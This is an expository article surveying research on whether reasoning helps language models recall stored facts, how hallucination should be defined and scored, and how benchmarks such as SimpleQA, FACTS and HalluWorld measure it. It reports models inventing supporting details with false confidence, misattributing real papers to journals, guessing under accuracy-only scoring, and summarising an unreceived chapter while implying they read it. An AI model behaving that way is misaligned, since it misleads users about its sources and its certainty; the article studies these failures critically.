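
In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. A developer can switch these models' reasoning on or off without changing the weights, so a difference in scores cannot come from different stored facts. Without web access, the models answered 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which covers facts such as a book's author or a person's spouse.

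The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With 5 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%.

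The advantage of reasoning persisted, and often widened, as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. For Qwen3-32B on the SimpleQA questions, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of *k*. This means some correct answers were practically out of reach without reasoning. If reasoning had only made likely answers likelier, its advantage would have shrunk with more attempts, because the model would eventually have found those answers without it.

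Weaker models gained more than stronger ones. The gains were no larger on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, which suggests that breaking a question into steps was not the main benefit. The test included few complex questions, though, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts is correct, which matters less to someone who receives a single answer and cannot tell whether it is correct. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-answer accuracy also rose, from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions.

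### Extra computation and related facts

One possible reason is that a longer text before the answer lets the network do more computation, regardless of the text's content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose to 26.2% on SimpleQA and 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once, with the model still in reasoning mode, helped consistently less, so the length of the filler mattered. On SimpleQA, however, more filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens and then made the results worse.

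On the Pennington question, for example, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. Yet in its reasoning it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

The other explanation is that recalling related facts primes the model to recall the answer. The researchers had another model extract the facts from each reasoning trace, then removed any that repeated the question or gave the correct answer or the model's own answer. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. It did considerably better with these lists than with meaningless text of similar length, and the lists recovered most of the gain in pass@k.

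For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order. It correctly answered Birendra when given that list without the statement identifying the tenth king, but named the seventh king when given filler text instead.

A list could still give away the answer by mentioning it in another context. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the lists helped less, but still clearly more than the filler, so such mentions cannot explain the whole effect.

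Gekhman and colleagues conclude that related facts account for most of the benefit of reasoning. This conclusion fits the results over many attempts better than the single-answer results, where the filler alone produced most of the improvement in accuracy on both sets of questions. Related facts seem to matter more for reaching answers that the model would otherwise hardly ever give.

### When the model invents a related fact

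The model writes these related facts itself, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each one with web search. On SimpleQA, reasoning that contained only true facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for reasoning that contained at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this gap could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared workings for the same question, using only questions with at least ten workings with false facts and at least ten without. They plotted the success rate of the workings with false facts against that of the workings without them and fitted a line. The line's slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. They take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts lower the success rate.

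The slope is weaker evidence than it looks that false facts in the working cause wrong answers. Some of the rates may rest on only ten answers, and random error in the rates for clean workings would pull the slope below 1 even if false facts did no harm. A false fact and a wrong answer may also share a cause, such as confusing two people with the same name early in the working. Inserting false facts into clean workings and comparing the answers would test this more directly. Harm is still plausible, because if true facts in the context can prime a right answer, false ones can presumably prime a wrong one.

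The researchers also simulated choosing among the workings. Keeping only those that stated facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised it from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8% respectively. These gains are small for the effort, since a system that can check every fact on the web could usually look up the answer instead. In a blog post of the same name, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) suggest a more practical use, rewarding models for correct intermediate facts during training.

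### Stored facts that a model cannot recall at once

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined how much knowledge there is for reasoning to recover, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the article up to where the answer appeared and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To count as recalling the fact, the model then had to answer four questions about it without the article. Two reversed the fact, for instance by asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played.

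Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and only 11–12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of those it apparently had not stored. This is what one would expect if reasoning mainly helps with recall.

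The gap between storage and recall looks larger because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. The article's opening, typically about 100 words, might also let a model infer some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Neither problem explains why reasoning helped so much more with stored facts.

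Reasoning for longer helps much less. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models more time to reason about closed-book questions. For most models, accuracy did not improve consistently, and wrong answers often increased. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning length grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

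In one example of step-by-step reasoning, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure" and gave the wrong answer, 2005.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also derive a limit from information theory. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *c*, *R* the model's answer and *p* the trained model. If *I* measures how much information one thing carries about another, then:

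*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *p* | *c*)

Longer reasoning cannot give a model's answer more information about the truth than the trained model already holds. This is compatible with the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because reasoning can still recover a fact that is stored in the weights but that the model misses when it answers quickly. Gekhman and colleagues also used a different measure, pass@k, which counts one right answer in 100 as a success even if the other 99 are wrong, while Zhao, Hooi and Ng counted every wrong answer as a hallucination.

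Models may be poor at reasoning that recalls stored facts because much of their training uses mathematics and code. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), gpt-oss-20b already reasoned by default, but adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt still raised its score by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same instruction did not help with mathematics.

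### Journal articles to order

Reasoning can also change what a model does when the facts it recalls do not fit the request. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The best-known work on these topics mostly appeared at conferences, so the request was hard to satisfy. The models had no search tools, and the prompt required them to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers. They could express doubt only through a confidence score. Twenty students then searched Google Scholar for each reference.

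The table shows the share of the 250 references in each condition. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off completely, so its lower setting was "minimal".

| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real work, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real work moved to a false journal | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
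| Invented work | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these faults | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |
| All details correct, whatever the type of work | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

With reasoning, both models broke the journals-only rule much less often but attributed more real papers to journals that had not published them. One reference produced with reasoning listed a well-known NeurIPS conference paper as an article in an IEEE journal, with false volume and page numbers. This kind of error is hard to notice because a reader who searches for the title will find a real paper by the right people. Both models also invented more works, although for GPT-5.2 the increase could be due to chance.

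Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest rule-breaking with distortions that are harder to detect. The fourth row supports a more favourable view. It shows the references that remain after subtracting the three faults. These were presumably to real journal articles, as the prompt requested, and GPT-5.2 produced about five times as many with reasoning. Reasoning made fully correct references more common for GPT-5.2 but less common for Gemini.

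Niimi did not examine the models' workings, so the results do not show whether either model detected that it was misplacing a paper. The prompt also gave the models no option to abstain, so, as in Usman's experiment with compulsory fields, some of the false details may be due to the prompt's format.

### Questions about people

In April 2025, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported how two new reasoning models performed on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, at 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, but said the cause needed more research.

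If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Answering more questions does not fully explain o3's higher hallucination rate, because about 36% of its answers were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's. The figures also do not show that reasoning causes hallucination, since o1 is a reasoning model too. Willison (2025) noted on his blog that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved so many headlines.

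Training is probably part of the cause. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that rewarding a model only for its final answer led to more false statements in its reasoning, sometimes even when the answer was right. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models generally hallucinated less when developers trained them first on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Models trained with only one of these stages did not reliably improve.

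The reasoning version of GPT-5 hallucinated much less than o3 and o4-mini on a related test, FActScore, which checks the claims in biographies that models write. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives hallucination rates without web access of 3.7% for GPT-5, 24.2% for o3 and 37.7% for o4-mini. These figures are not comparable with the PersonQA scores, because a model writing a biography can choose which facts to include.

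Much of the improvement on SimpleQA comes from models declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares o4-mini with the small reasoning version of GPT-5. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A reasoning model can therefore make far fewer errors by declining more questions, without recalling any more facts.

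### Dividing the credit between knowledge and reasoning

If reasoning helps with recall, it becomes harder to say how much of a score comes from each. Yang tried to divide the credit by having 15 open models answer multiple-choice questions in two ways. In the fast mode, a model answered immediately, and its accuracy counted as knowledge. In the slow mode, it reasoned before settling on an answer, and any improvement counted as reasoning:

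reasoning gain = (wrong fast answers × share corrected) − (right fast answers × share spoiled)

The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 53.9% of the MMLU exam questions correctly in the fast mode. Reasoning corrected 29.9% of its wrong answers but made 32.8% of its right ones wrong. Its score therefore fell by about 3.9 points (53.9 × 0.328 − 46.1 × 0.299).

Averaged across models, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered it by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Larger models improved mainly in the fast mode. From the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 32-billion-parameter one, fast accuracy rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from reasoning rose by only 5.4. Most of the increase in that gain came from a fall in the share of right answers that reasoning changed to wrong ones, from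 32.8% to 6.8%. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, had a larger gain of 7.9 points, so training can matter more than size.

The loss in history seems to conflict with the recall gains that Gekhman and colleagues found. The form of the questions may explain part of the difference, because a multiple-choice test includes the answer and the model has to recognise it instead of recalling it. Calderon and colleagues found that models recognised the answers to reversed questions as easily as the answers to direct ones, but were worse at producing the answers to reversed questions. Most of Yang's models also had no special training in reasoning, and QwQ, which did, gained 4.1 points in history.

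The larger problem is the assumption that a fast answer measures knowledge. If a model answers 2019 immediately and corrects this to 2018 after reasoning, this method counts the improvement as reasoning, although the model only recalled a date already stored in its weights. Fast answers to mathematical questions can also include some calculation inside the network. The two modes separate what a model can answer immediately from what it can answer after more work, and both can involve recall and reasoning.

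Even without written reasoning, a model's test results can vary widely for the same stored facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct direct answers. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions still rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Before this training, the models could usually have found the newly recalled answers if given 256 attempts per question, so the training had mostly made existing knowledge easier to reach.

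A closed-book test with reasoning off therefore sets a lower limit on what a model has stored. With reasoning on, the test can overstate what is stored, because the model may infer an answer it never stored. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues kept reasoning off in their storage test and supplied the original article as a reminder instead.

This weakens claims that knowledge and reasoning can be separated when those claims rest on comparing fast and slow answers. It weakens the evidence from *SynthWorlds* less, because *SynthWorlds* changed the names in the documents but not how the model answered. Experiments that disable parts of a network have a related problem, since disabling components used in reasoning could also stop a model from recalling facts that it can recall only by reasoning. Researchers could check for this by testing the damaged model on the same facts with reasoning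 off, with reasoning on and with the original article as a reminder.

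## How to judge hallucination when the model may already know the text

A summary's score can change a lot depending on whether each statement has to match the supplied text or the real work.

### Twenty statements about one chapter

Suppose a user pastes in the first chapter of *Dracula*, in which Jonathan Harker travels to the Count's castle, and asks for a summary. The model's summary makes 20 statements. The chapter supports 15 of them. Three more are true of the novel but not stated in this chapter, such as the claim that the coachman who collects Harker is the Count in disguise. The last two are false, such as the claim that Harker travels by ship.

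The summary is 75% faithful (15 ÷ 20) and 90% factual (18 ÷ 20). Its hallucination rate is 25% if the three true additions count as hallucinations and 10% if they do not.

A strict marker counts details that are not in the chapter as hallucinations. This is simple to check because the marker needs only the chapter, which is what the user asked about. Such details can also cause problems for readers. Stoker does not reveal the coachman's identity until later, so the summary spoils a surprise, and a student who cited the first chapter for it would be wrong.

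In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) argued for separating true additions in a summary from false ones. In one of their examples, a news article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article supports neither the title nor the first name, but both are correct and help the reader.

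Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries of BBC articles by BART, a summarisation system of the time. The articles supported 68% of them. Of the rest, 441 were true additions, 421 were false or impossible to confirm, and 55 misused something from the article. So about half of the additions were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found more than 90% of additions to be wrong. Much of the difference may come from what each study counted. Maynez and colleagues judged whole phrases, which a single wrong date can make false, while Cao and colleagues judged each name, date and number separately.

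They also tried to detect false additions automatically. For each name, one model calculated its probability from the rest of the summary alone, and another calculated it with the article as well. If the article hardly raises a name's probability, the article probably provides no evidence for that name. A simple classifier used these two probabilities and whether the name appeared in the article. It correctly judged whether a name was factual 91% of the time, compared with 81% for checking only whether the name appeared in the article. Both methods scored 93% at detecting names the article didn't support, whether true or false. The probability method also has a weakness with famous subjects, because a popular mistake, such as the claim that sunlight kills Stoker's Dracula, is probable even without the source.

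The wording of an addition matters as well as its truth. In a summary of the first chapter, "the coachman is the Count" falsely implies that the chapter reveals this, while "the coachman, who later turns out to be the Count" does not. A marker can avoid much of the dispute by reporting all three numbers (15, 3 and 2) and noting whether the model labelled its additions. Readers can then decide whether true additions are acceptable for their purpose. They might welcome them in a news digest but not in a summary of a witness statement.

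### What the summary has to match

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace most disputes over what counts as hallucination to unstated assumptions. In their example, a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is a hallucination if the passage is the standard, even though it is true in the real world.

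They ask evaluators to specify a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which is the part of that world available to the model; and a conflict policy, which determines which source to follow when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

The three additions to the *Dracula* summary are true if the reference world is the whole novel. If it is only the chapter, their truth is unknown, so they are still not hallucinations. They become false only if the evaluator adds a rule that anything absent from the chapter did not happen. The strict view depends on such a rule, or on counting unsupported claims as hallucinations as well as false ones.

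Evaluators can also miss some invented claims by labelling them "unknown". In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model claims that Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, has a population of two million, and they label the claim unknown. Anyone without the unpublished nitrate report would give the same label to a percentage that a model made up for it. To catch such inventions, an evaluator has to check whether the model had any support for a claim, as well as whether the claim is false.

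### An accurate summary of a chapter that never arrived

Now suppose the upload fails and the model writes 20 correct statements about the chapter from memory, without mentioning that it has not received the text. The summary is 100% factual, and there is no supplied text for it to be unfaithful to, but the user wrongly believes that the model read the chapter.

The summary can do harm even if the user wanted the plot and got it. The user may have tried to upload an abridged edition or a student's rewritten version, in which case the summary describes a different text. The user will also trust the next summary just as much, and if the next text is the nitrate report and that upload fails too, a model that behaves the same way will invent the report's contents.

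Liu and colleagues' definition covers part of this problem, because it includes claims about the model's own situation. Under this definition, a model that claims to have clicked a nonexistent button is hallucinating. By the same reasoning, so is a model that writes "I have read the chapter" when it received no chapter. If the model makes no such statement, an evaluator has to decide whether answering the request implies it. It usually does, because people normally read an attachment before summarising it.

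So the summary is accurate but still at fault, because it misleads the user about its source. One sentence saying that the model could not open the page would fix this. GPT-4 explained this before answering Willison's question about Intel processors.

### Why rare facts lead to errors

Some errors from memory are a predictable result of training. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum rate for these errors. The proof concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, before a developer turns it into an assistant. It covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

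The model also has to be calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Similarly, a calibrated language model generates pieces of information about as often, on average, as they occur in real text.

New documents will contain some facts that are missing from the training data, however large it is. One can estimate how many from the number of facts that appear in the training data exactly once. If many facts appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly the same total probability that new facts have in real text. But it cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the plausible false ones, which far outnumber them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

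In the simplest version of the result, with at least 99% probability over the possible sets of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − *m* − 300 × *F* ÷ *H* − 7 ÷ √*n*

*n* is the number of training documents, *s* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*, *m* is the model's miscalibration, *F* is the number of true facts of this kind and *H* is the number of plausible false ones. If a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear only once, *s* is 20% and the last term is 0.7%. If the model is also perfectly calibrated and *H* is vastly larger than *F*, at least about 19% of what it generates will be false.

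The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which the training data contains no errors, each document has at most one such fact, the model writes without a prompt, and no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Kalai and Vempala expect hallucination to be more likely in real conditions.

The theorem has little bearing on famous books. Thousands of documents describe the plot of *Dracula*, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong. It also does not cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala know of no clear statistical argument that models must make errors about a supplied document, because a program could in principle compare the output with the document and remove the mistakes. The theorem therefore does not show that the ship in the *Dracula* summary was unavoidable.

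In September 2025 Kalai and Vempala extended the argument to prompts and abstentions with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI. They compared writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A pretrained model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge an equal mix of valid and false statements, minus two usually small corrections. Birthdays are one example, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", and it gave three different wrong dates.

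The four published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in 2026. They acknowledge that rarity does not explain invented references. Publications usually appear several times in the training data, on authors' web pages and in indexes, yet models often make up references. They suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does.

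### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage developers from training models to abstain. An exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank rewards guessing, even when the chance of being right is 1%. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but might still score it below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

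They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question so that the model can take it into account. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t* ÷ (1 − *t*). If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. (The September 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) A model that answers at 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, on average and would do better to abstain. At 80% confidence, it scores 0.2 on average. Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

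The rule does not settle the dispute about true additions. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong statement, the *Dracula* summary scores 18 − 6 = 12 if the three true additions count as right and 15 − 15 = 0 if they count as wrong. A shorter summary with only the 15 supported statements would score 15 either way.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four models SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to test whether the rule would change which systems look best. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a more cautious method, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows average scores, first by plain accuracy and then with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. For the penalty scores, the researchers told the model in the prompt that abstaining would earn half credit, which creates the same incentive as the penalty.

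| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, cautious | With penalty, ordinary | With penalty, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the cautious method for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it for all four if they used the stated penalty. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model's ordinary answers scored below zero, so each model would have scored higher by never answering.

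Instructions can greatly affect how often a model guesses. Without any mention of scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When told always to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Guessing added fewer than six percentage points of right answers and about 56 points of wrong ones, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

### Objections to the rule

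Some researchers think no scoring rule can end hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. OpenAI replies that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. For example, a system made of a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to any question it couldn't answer with them.

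The two sides mostly use different definitions. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as a mismatch with the correct output, so declining to answer would presumably count, whereas OpenAI counts only false statements. OpenAI's reply is sound but limited, because its example system could not summarise anything. The reply doesn't establish how few errors a useful model can make.

Another objection is that benchmarks are only part of the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so models learn to sound sure regardless of what benchmarks reward. The SimpleQA experiment does not resolve this objection, because it shows that the new scoring would favour a cautious system but did not include training a model under that scoring to see whether it hallucinated less.

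Users also rarely state a threshold, and some mistakes are more serious than others, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges. A made-up expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Stating the penalty makes a test fair, but it does not teach a model which threshold a user would want when they haven't stated one.

Liu and colleagues add that abstaining can hide a failure without fixing it. If a web agent fails to detect a page's "Submit" button, admitting uncertainty avoids a false claim but leaves the form unsent. Similarly, a model could avoid false sentences in a summary by leaving out everything difficult, so an evaluator also has to check whether the summary covers the important events.

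### Closed-book tests

Current benchmarks mostly measure either recall or fidelity to a document. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) measures recall with 1,000 short questions that the model must answer without tools. It is a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA, which had some wrong reference answers and an uneven mix of topics.

*AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 harder questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It tells models to answer only when confident, and it subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5:

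index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. In 2026 the website Live in the Future listed GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of all questions, so its index would be about 20 (57 minus 37). The same list gave hallucination rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, so those models were much more likely to decline to answer when they didn't know.

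A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it ahead of 33 of the 36 models tested at the launch in November 2025. The index therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it, although no real model came close to declining everything, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

Closed-book tests cannot show whether a model ignores a document or adds to it, because they do not supply one. Accuracy on short answers may also fail to predict accuracy on long ones. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether a model that improves on short questions will also make fewer errors in longer text.

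### Tests of fidelity to a document

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, tests whether long answers keep to a supplied document. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the original version, which had 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Three model judges first decided whether an answer was eligible, and then whether the document supported it. The second version, with improved judges, is part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which also has a closed-book test of 2,104 questions whose answers are all in Wikipedia. The table shows some of the leaderboard's scores from December 2025, in per cent.

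| Model | Fidelity to a document | Closed-book recall | Average of all four FACTS tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 45.9 |

o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same average but opposite strengths. o3 recalled nearly twice as many facts, and Claude kept to the document far more often. Gemini 3 Pro recalled more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was less faithful. The two tests differ in difficulty, so one should compare models within a column and not read much into the gap between a model's two scores. Even so, someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn little from the recall score.

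A fidelity test can find statements that the document does not support, but it cannot show where the supported ones came from. If a model wrote all 15 supported statements about *Dracula* from memory, it would get full credit for them. The test also does not penalise a model for repeating a document's mistakes. Judging can also be unreliable, since a model judge may use its own stored knowledge, as happened with book summaries.

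### Tests in an invented world

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies its definition of hallucination to three worlds in which a program has a record of every fact. The first is a grid on which a simulated agent moves among doors, fires and floods. The second is chess. The third consists of records of an AI agent's work on a Linux computer, including the commands it typed and their results. The researchers can control exactly what the model is shown, and a program marks the answers, so the test doesn't need another model as a judge.

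In the computer records, GPT-5.5 made errors on 5.9% of questions overall. It almost never misread a value it was given (0.9%), but when the record did not contain enough information to answer, it gave a definite answer 23.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 39.4% of the time. A summariser has a similar task when a chapter leaves something open, because it must recognise that the text does not settle the question. In the simpler grid world, GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer without enough information on only 0.1% of questions, so a good result in a simple test may not carry over to a long, messy document.

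In the chess test, some positions came with a second description in which two pieces had swapped places. With both descriptions present, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. This resembles a conflict between a text and a model's memory, except that both descriptions were in the context.

*HalluWorld* counts every false answer as a hallucination, which makes the term very broad. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 48.3% of the chess questions without step-by-step reasoning and 0.3% with it. Many of those errors were probably miscalculations about where the pieces could go, which most people would not call hallucinations. The two settings also had very different length limits, which exaggerates the gap.

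*HalluWorld* does little to test recall. Only 21 of its 529 questions about computer records check whether a model replaces what it has observed with something it learned in training. The test can therefore find errors of observation and reasoning, but it would miss most cases in which knowledge of a famous novel or a common belief affects a summary.

### Four controls for an evaluator

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model used a supplied text can combine the methods from these tests with four controls.

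The evaluator should also run the task without the text, asking for a summary of the first chapter of *Dracula* from memory and marking it against the same 20 statements. Suppose the model produces nine of the 15 supported statements. It may still have taken those nine from the chapter when it was given the text, but the evaluator can no longer be sure. The other six are much better evidence that the model read the chapter. The evaluator should repeat this run several times with web search off.

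**An evaluator can use texts newer than the model's knowledge cutoff.** The model cannot have stored such a text, but the evaluator has to check whether extracts appeared earlier, or whether the text is a sequel whose characters the model already knows. It is still useful to run the model without the text, because it can guess some of the content from the title and genre. Results on new texts are also weak evidence about old ones, since a model may keep strictly to an unknown novel and still add remembered scenes to a summary of *Dracula*.

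**Renaming the people and places** keeps the rest of the text, so the difficulty hardly changes, and the resulting fall in the score is the knowledge advantage gap. New names may not disguise a famous story. A young Englishman who visits a nobleman's castle and meets wolves on the way is still recognisable. If another model can still identify the book, the evaluator has to change more. Altering a few details gives more direct evidence that the model is using stored knowledge. In the first chapter of *Dracula*, an innkeeper's wife gives Harker a crucifix. If the evaluator changes it to a silver coin throughout and the summary still mentions a crucifix, the model took that detail from its weights.

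**Some trials should leave out the text.** The request still refers to an attached chapter, and the model should point out that there is none. The evaluator may also accept a summary from memory if the model clearly labels it as one. Some of these trials should name famous books and others obscure reports, since a familiar title may make a model more likely to write a summary anyway. The model must be free to reply that nothing was attached, so the trial should not require it to fill in a form. These trials need to be mixed with ordinary ones, because otherwise a model that always reported a missing attachment would get full marks. Of the four controls, only this one catches a model that writes an accurate summary and lets the user believe it has read the text.
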